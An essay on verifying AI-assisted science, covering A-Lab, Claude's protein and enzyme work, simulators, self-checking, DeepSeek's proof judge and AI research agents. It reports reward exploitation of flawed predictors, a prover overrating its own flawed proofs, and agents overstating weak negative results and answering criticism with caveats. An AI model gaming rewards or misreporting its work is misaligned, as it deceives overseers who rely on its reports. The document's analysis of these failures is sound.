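A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested how to make each one, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients.

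The robots shone X-rays at the powder to identify what they had made. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. Software compared the measured pattern with those of expected compounds and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If it was less than half, A-Lab tried another recipe.

Chemists began to criticise the results within days. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues published a detailed reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They found that the automatic analysis was unreliable and that some of its fits were too poor to identify anything. Their most damaging objection was that the software can find a good match for an ordered compound in a powder that contains the disordered version. When a compound contains two similar metals,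 they occupy their places in a fixed pattern in an ordered crystal, while either metal may occupy any of those places in a disordered one. Both crystals share most of their X-ray peaks, and the ordered one adds only a few, which are often faint.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds chemists already knew, and that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Ceder acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but said the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He stood by the claim that A-Lab had made the compounds.

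The reply defends the robots reasonably well. They ran hundreds of recipes with little help, and many of these produced a crystalline powder. The reply is less convincing about the claim of new materials, which depended on the software the critics had faulted for misreading the powders. The failure was mainly in this checker, and a better source of recipes would not have helped, because the software would have misread those powders too. Each false success also ended the search for that compound.

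The predictions were also partly to blame. The calculations that chose the targets and the software that looked for them both assumed ordered crystals, so the check shared the proposals' error, as in the example of the light detector and the glowing molecules.

### Proteins that bind to a target

A protein binder is a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen molecule, for example to block it. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from a campaign in which Claude designed binders for 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed 354 of the 1,320 designs, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate ranged from 22% to 35% depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% in typical current work.

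Claude ran the design work from start to finish, but it used existing specialist programs to design the proteins and predict their shapes. The result is therefore better evidence that a language model can operate such programs well than of what the model has learned about proteins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the designs, though Anthropic reported the results itself.

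The typical rate of 10% to 15% is a weak baseline because it comes from other projects, whose targets may have been harder. Comparing designs for the same target is fairer, and The Next Web reports that Claude beat human experts on some targets. A confirmed binder would still need much more testing before it could become a drug, because the test shows only that the protein binds to its target, not that it is safe or effective in the body.

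These proposals were good enough for a noisy test to be useful. If the binding test had the same error rates as the enzyme test, where one answer in a thousand was right, about 87% of the confirmed binders would still be real.

Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, according to *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026). For 15 targets that is at most $150,000, or about $420 per confirmed binder, before laboratory costs. Claude has since rewritten more than 30 of the specialist programs to run about four times as fast on average. This makes designs cheaper but doesn't speed up the tests, so testing will take a larger share of the time and money. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have come from fields where checking is relatively fast.

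### Anthropic's enzyme claim

A month later, on September 23rd, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had found a new enzyme system in nature. The work concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use such enzymes in many laboratory methods, and a new kind might lead to new tools.

The scientists gave Claude five examples of these enzymes and told it to look for others in databases of genes from microbes and viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One of the 20 came from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a row of repeated stretches of DNA, each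 about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART and compared it to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that has a similar row of repeats and that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

The search ran without human intervention, according to the technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). In the second phase, Anthropic's scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the laboratory work.

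That work has established little so far. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that when the virus infects a bacterium, the repeats produce a lot of RNA in separate pieces. The repeats are therefore more than a pattern in the sequence. But the researchers had not shown that the enzyme is active, and they did not know what the system does for the virus. They could test for activity by comparing an infection that has the working enzyme with one that has a disabled copy, to see whether new DNA appears only in the first. The agents found ART in less than a day, but most of the laboratory checking was still to be done.

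A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since coming across them in 2022. They had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had not published anything. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the group had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with them. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

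Mestre told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators, but said he had no proof that any of this had led to the discovery. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the enzymes and had guided the agents towards them. He also disputed the comparison with CRISPR. In his view, the enzymes are retrons, a known type of system in which a reverse transcriptase makes DNA from an RNA template.

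Mestre's group may well have found the system first, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had published it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, also said that many researchers knew about these systems. It is harder to tell whether Claude noticed the repeats by itself. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), the session record shows an agent reading the raw DNA, remarking on the repeats, counting them and measuring the distances between them. Anthropic also gave the same DNA to seven of its models. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats at least 90% of the time. When it was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a stretch long enough to include more than one repeat.

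So a capable model can find the repeats without having seen anyone's notes, if it looks at the right stretch of DNA. The test can't show why the agents picked this enzyme out of 200,000 others. A model trained on the Copenhagen group's work might be more likely to look at it. Outsiders can't check the training data, but Anthropic could address the question by publishing its exact prompts, which Zimmer says it had not described, and by repeating the search with a model trained before the group began sharing its findings.

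### Simulators as substitutes

A simulator is a program that computes what would happen under a set of rules. It avoids the wait for a laboratory experiment, and it can run thousands of trials at once, start each one afresh and give the same result every time. The rules of chess or Freeciv define the game completely. For a robot or a chemical reaction, however, someone wrote the rules to resemble the world, and the simulator will give wrong answers without warning wherever they don't.

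OpenAI measured this difference in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A robot hand had to turn a block to a series of requested positions without dropping it. The neural network controlling the hand trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about a hundred years. It typically reached the maximum of 50 positions in a row in the simulator, but only 13 on the real hand.

Even this required OpenAI to vary the friction, the block's size and weight, and many other properties between simulated trials, so that the network had to learn movements that worked across the whole range. A network trained without this variation scored just as well in the simulator but typically failed on the real hand before reaching a single position.

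Training can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as it can exploit a flawed test. If a simulated block is slightly stickier than the real one, training will favour grips that depend on the extra stickiness.

### A language model that predicts research results

For many questions, nobody can write adequate rules for a simulator. Researchers can instead train a network on records of what happened, or put such records in a language model's prompt, and use the model's predictions as the simulator. Trained models can be very accurate in text games, but a model's forecast of a research result is a guess, because the model cannot compute the result.

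Lin and colleagues relied on such guesses. They put the results of 100 real experiments in the prompt of a language model, GPT-6 Sol, and had it predict how much each new proposal would reduce the loss. They used these predictions as the reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to make better proposals. The predictions replaced the checker in RLVR, so the researchers could score nearly 25,000 proposals without running most of them.

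This creates a problem even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose 1,000 proposals all have a true gain of 0, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated proposal will have a predicted gain of about 3.2, all of it error. Training then makes similar proposals more common, so the predictor overestimates a growing share of them.

To limit this, the team paused training three times, ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the true results to its prompt. This took another 100 real experiments. They also tested a predictor that had only the original 100 results, and measured how often each predictor correctly picked the better of two proposals. Guessing would be right half the time.

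| | Early in training | At the end of extended training |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with its original records only | 72% | 37% |
| Predictor with added real results | 61% to 69% throughout | 61% |

Without corrections, the predictor became worse than a coin flip because the proposals shifted towards changes it overrated. One change to a training method was predicted to score between +0.7 and +1.25 but actually scored −1.46. The uncorrected system came to include this change in 79% of its proposals for one family of models, compared with 8% for the corrected system after its first round of corrections.

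The trained Qwen model did well on new tasks when the researchers tested its proposals with real experiments. For ordinary language models, its proposals reduced the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's reduced it by about 0.006, even though its prompt included the results of 300 real experiments. Before training, Qwen's proposals had made the loss worse on average, and 70% of them did harm; after training, about 39% still did. Generating all the data cost $40,100, whereas 25,600 real experiments would cost $5 million at the same average price.

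Lin and colleagues attribute the success to checking the highest-rated proposals, where an overestimate does most damage. The evidence for this explanation is less clear than their main result. When they checked randomly chosen proposals instead, the average gain fell from 0.017 to 0.011. But a system that started with 200 results and received no corrections reached 0.015. Random checking therefore did worse than no checking, which inefficiency alone should not cause. They suggest that random results may mislead the predictor, though some of the difference may be chance.

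Their laboratory is also unusually convenient because a program runs each experiment and measures the loss, nobody has to prepare a sample, and a failed run harms nobody. In chemistry, the measured result could be wrong as well as the prediction, because of a bad reagent or a misread powder, and adding a wrong result to the prompt would distort every later reward.

### The big-world argument

Sutton and Javed think that no simulator can be a lasting substitute for the world. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called training on synthetic data "just a big mistake". Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and a good approximation of one part will be poor elsewhere, so the agent has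 to keep learning as it moves into new situations.

A simulator written by people covers even less of the world. Sutton's example was the investors he was talking to. Their thoughts mattered a great deal to him, but no program could have generated data about those thoughts. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are any good. If he wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out how to simulate one, and their knowledge would limit what the drone could learn.

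The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them for real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, compared them with real driving and corrected them repeatedly. He asked why the system should not do this itself. He did not object to simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent can correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

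Every simulator is simpler than the world, but to be useful it only has to be right about whatever determines which available action is best. Someone comparing two ways of making tea, for example, can ignore nearly everything about the kitchen.

Drone racing is a good test because Javed chose a drone for his own example. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called Swift in simulation and then raced it against three champion human pilots on a real course. Swift won 15 of 25 races. The simulator didn't need to model the whole world, because the course was fixed and the physics of a small aircraft is well understood. However, Swift relied on the course looking much as it had in training, so a change in lighting that the human pilots could handle could have confused it.

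Swift's success also supports part of Javed's case. The team recorded real flights and used them to correct the simulator's errors about how the drone moved and what it saw. Lin and colleagues also had to correct their predictor with real data, and it became useless when they didn't. Both projects relied mostly on a simulator and needed only a small amount of real data to correct it. Sutton's claim that synthetic data is a mistake is therefore too strong, but he and Javed are right that a simulator needs correction from the world, especially when a training algorithm can exploit its errors.

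Lin and colleagues' corrections were also mostly automatic, which partly achieves what Javed wants. One model made the proposals, another turned them into working code, and the measured results went back to the predictor. People still chose the tasks, the first experiments and the measure of success.

This arrangement depends on getting real results quickly. The predictor scored about 120 proposals for every real experiment, and each experiment took less than two hours. A clinical trial takes months or years. A model that learned to propose treatments from a simulated patient could exploit the same error in the simulation in thousands of proposals before the first real patient's result came back.

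## Whether models can check their own work where no program can

A language model can judge a proposed answer in seconds, even when testing it by experiment would take months. That judgement is useful only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them, which depends on both the task and the model.

### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku means trying many combinations of digits, but anyone can check the finished grid by reading through its rows, columns and boxes. Not all work is easier to check than to do. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. An article by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody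 else would have detected. A program could not have found them without information from Bray.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. By his criteria, answers are easy to check when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and answers can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size meets all five conditions. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this sort within a few years.

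Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025. He wrote that traditional software automates tasks people can specify, while neural networks automate tasks they can verify, and that verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks AI will take over. He thought progress on tasks that can't be verified would have to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation.

This is a good rule of thumb for RLVR, which can't work without a checker, but it is less convincing as a law. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that these are easy to check, but he also notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. There are therefore few such benchmarks for comparison. Language models also learned to translate and summarise mostly by imitating text, without a program that could tell a good translation from a bad one.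 The O'Reilly article warns that building the checkers might prove harder than training the models.

### The generation-verification gap

A task may be easy to check in principle and still be hard for a particular model to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure this. A model answers the same question many times and then judges each of its answers. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from keeping only the answers it accepts:

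gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts, and its own judgement accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts:

right and accepted: 60 × 0.9 = 54

wrong and accepted: 40 × 0.5 = 20

share of accepted answers that are right: 54 ÷ 74 ≈ 73%

The gap is 13 percentage points. If the model also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, it would keep 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones. It would gain nothing, because 54 ÷ 90 is 60%. The same is true whenever it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether that rate is high or low. In the example, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, compared with 16 for the enzyme test.

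The attempts also have to vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it can reject that answer but has no better one to choose.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one. A model can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't learned, and on trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly.

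The results for four-by-four Sudokus were more surprising. Checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models, with about 70 billion weights, benefited from checking their own answers. One of them, Qwen-2-72B, was right 9% of the time before filtering and 26% after. The smaller models apparently could not apply the rules reliably enough to check a grid. Song and colleagues suggest that these models' training text contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudokus.

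A model can also train on the answers it accepts and then repeat the process. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem but worse with many, which suggests they had stopped producing some rare correct answers. This loop supplies no new information, so a model that wrongly accepts an answer will learn to give it more often.

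*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts, using a different measure. The researchers invented facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models could tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. With more training, this gap usually shrank or disappeared. The finding doesn't conflict with the trivia result, because here the researchers supplied the wrong candidates, whereas in the trivia test the wrong answers were the model's own, which are presumably harder for it to reject.

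Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on sentences that gave a different cure. The models started naming the new cure, but accepted both cures when asked about each separately. None of the training sentences stated that the old cure was wrong. Scientific corrections also often give a new value without mentioning the old one. A model might therefore report the corrected value of a measurement and still approve a calculation that uses the outdated one.

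### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023 several research teams reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these teams had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

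On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one round of self-review reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options were often loosely relevant to the question, and asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them. The loss of accuracy also depended on how the request was worded. With a more neutral prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on the mathematics problems, or one question out of 200.

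Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgement with that of programs that always judge correctly. They used four kinds of puzzle:

- making 24 from four numbers by arithmetic
- colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match
- planning how to stack blocks
- planning how to stack blocks when the puzzle disguises the names of the actions and objects

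The researchers tested GPT-4 in four ways. In the first, it answered once. In the second, it criticised and revised its answer for up to 15 rounds. In the third, it answered the same prompt up to 15 times, stopping when a program accepted an answer. In the fourth, it gave 15 answers and the researchers took the most common one.

| Puzzle | One answer | Own criticism | Up to 15 answers, checked by a program | Most common of 15 answers |
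|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 6% |
| Colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 68% | 42% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 9% | 4% |

When Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's judgement separately, it accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (about 4%) and 25 of 382 incorrect ones (about 7%). Filtering by its judgement would therefore have made the results slightly worse.

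On the puzzles about making 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, which should have made it a useful filter. Poor judgement therefore can't explain why its score fell from 5% to 3% in the self-criticism test. That test also required GPT-4 to revise its answers using its own criticism, which was full of mistakes, and the fall is only two puzzles out of 100. Even correct criticism from a program helped little more than asking GPT-4 the same question again. Most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a reliable way to choose among them.

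### DeepSeek's trained judge

Both teams used existing models without training them further to judge answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check.

They took 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The judge had to list the faults in each proof and then give a score. Its reward depended on how close this was to the mathematicians' score:

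reward = 1 − |judge's score − mathematicians' score|

Under this formula, a judge could make up faults in a bad proof and still receive the full reward if it gave the proof the right score. The team therefore trained a second judge, again on mathematicians' ratings, to check whether the listed faults were real. Using the second judge's ratings as part of the reward raised the average quality score of the first judge's lists from 0.85 to 0.96. The second judge also produced those scores, so they are not independent evidence.

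They also had to train the model that wrote the proofs. At first, when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The team changed its reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an honest assessment of it. If the written assessment is otherwise sound, the possible rewards are:

| | Model gives its proof a 1 | Model gives its proof a 0 |
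|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Flawed proof | 0 | 0.24 |

A model that can't find a correct proof now does better by admitting it, and better still by fixing the flaw in its proof before it finishes.

In the final system, one model both wrote and judged the proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, judged each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to the mathematicians who marked the results, it fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

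So a language model can learn to check its own proofs well enough to improve them, at least at the level of these competitions. The early negative results came from models without such training, so they don't show a permanent limit. But the judge's standards originally came from mathematicians, who can find a fault in a proof by reading it carefully. Because such faults are in the text, the models' repeated judgements could replace the human scores entirely in the last two rounds of training. Chemists could train a similar judge to notice a missing control or a mistake in a calculation, but it couldn't learn from their scores whether an untried reaction works, because the chemists don't know that either.

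### Judges, rubrics and votes

Most open-ended work has neither a mechanical checker nor a large collection of expert scores. Developers often use a language model as the judge instead, give it a rubric (a written list of criteria), or generate several answers and see which is most common. All three can help, but they work badly when the judge makes the same mistakes as the author.

In the earlier example, the model's judgement accepted half of the wrong answers. If those acceptances were random, a second judgement would help, and 83% of the answers that passed twice would be right. Suppose instead that half of the wrong answers rest on a misconception that the judge shares. It accepts these every time and rejects all the other wrong answers. One round of judging still gives 73%, but after two rounds:

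right and accepted twice: 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 49

wrong and accepted twice: 20

share that are right: 49 ÷ 69 ≈ 71%

The second round removes some right answers and none of the remaining wrong ones, just as repeated tests removed working molecules but not the glowing ones. DeepSeek's 64 judgements per proof have the same weakness. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 times, but they would always miss a flaw that the model can never detect.

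A different model may make different mistakes. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with a more powerful judge and shrank with a more powerful author, whose mistakes were harder to detect. This is discouraging for developers of the best models, who have no stronger judge to use. Combining several ways of judging helped somewhat. For Qwen-2-72B, three methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points on their own, and keeping only the answers that all three accepted raised the gap to 3.7. All three methods used the same model, so they could still share a misconception.

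A rubric replaces a vague question, such as whether a research plan is good, with more specific ones. For a drug trial, the questions might be whether the researchers assigned patients at random, whether there were enough patients, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. A rubric makes careless judgements less likely, but it doesn't cover problems that nobody thought to include. If a model had judged A-Lab's reports by a rubric that assumed ordered crystals, it would have approved the misread powders. If the same model writes the rubric, the answer and the verdict, one false assumption can affect all three. And if developers use the rubric's score as a reward, training will favour answers that only appear to meet the criteria, as it does with weak tests.

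Agreement among answers works best when a question has one short right answer and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. On school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with one answer and 88.2% when they took the most common of nine. When copies of the model debated one another, also using nine responses, the result was right 83.0% of the time.

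A majority vote over a model's attempts strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time. If a common misconception lowers the chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 21% of the time. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, voting gave no real improvement. The puzzles had many valid solutions, so even correct answers often differed. Voting is still less useful for essays or research plans, since two good ones will hardly ever match.

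Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If NeurIPS had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted. A model trained to imitate such reviewers would learn from very noisy scores. A developer can also exploit the noise by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, there is an 88% chance that they will accept at least one of 20 bad papers.

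### Whether mathematical training carries over

Good judges may not be necessary if the skills a model learns in mathematics and code carry over to other fields, a possibility Patel raised with Sutton. In a later summary of Sutton's view, Patel noted that people design RLVR environments to teach particular skills. If those skills don't carry over, people will need to build a new environment for every field, and in many fields they don't know how.

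Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned through RLVR, with a reward for correct final answers to the same problems. The researchers then tested both copies on other tasks:

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RLVR |
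|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognising made-up claims | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The copy trained with RLVR improved on every test in the table, although it had practised only mathematics. The copy trained by imitation became much worse at some tasks. Its internal activity and choice of words had also changed more during training, which may be why it lost abilities. Among more than 20 other models trained for reasoning, those trained with reinforcement learning carried over their gains to other tasks more consistently.

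Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The planning score rose about sixfold with either method, which suggests that the base model often failed to give a usable answer and that both copies learned to produce one. The gain on medical questions was only 2.6 points. Practice in mathematics can teach a model to work through a problem and check its steps, but it can't teach the model which drug treats a disease.

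All these tests have known answers, so they don't show whether mathematical training helps a model predict new experiments. Some evidence suggests it doesn't help much by itself. The leading models that did no better than chance in Wen and colleagues' study of research ideas were already strong at mathematics and code. Patel therefore seems right that methods of reasoning carry over to some extent, but a model still needs facts about the new field, which training on mathematics doesn't supply.

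### Agents that try to do AI research

In AI research, a program can check whether an experiment's code runs, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

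For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' ideas, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings.

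Kirgis and colleagues did provide the agents with judges, telling them to send their drafts to another AI agent and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and they stopped with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent.

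The models here were better at judging research than at doing it, but that didn't lead to a good paper, because neither agent had produced a good attempt for them to select. DeepSeek's system had at least 64 proofs of each hard problem to choose from and could easily try many approaches. To act on a bad review, a research agent would have to abandon its approach and run new experiments, and neither agent made a fundamental change after the first ten hours.

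The verifier's law would predict the split between engineering and research judgement, since training a model to write code that passes tests is far easier than training it to choose good hypotheses. Two papers are too few to establish this, and choosing a good research question is hard for people too. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers.
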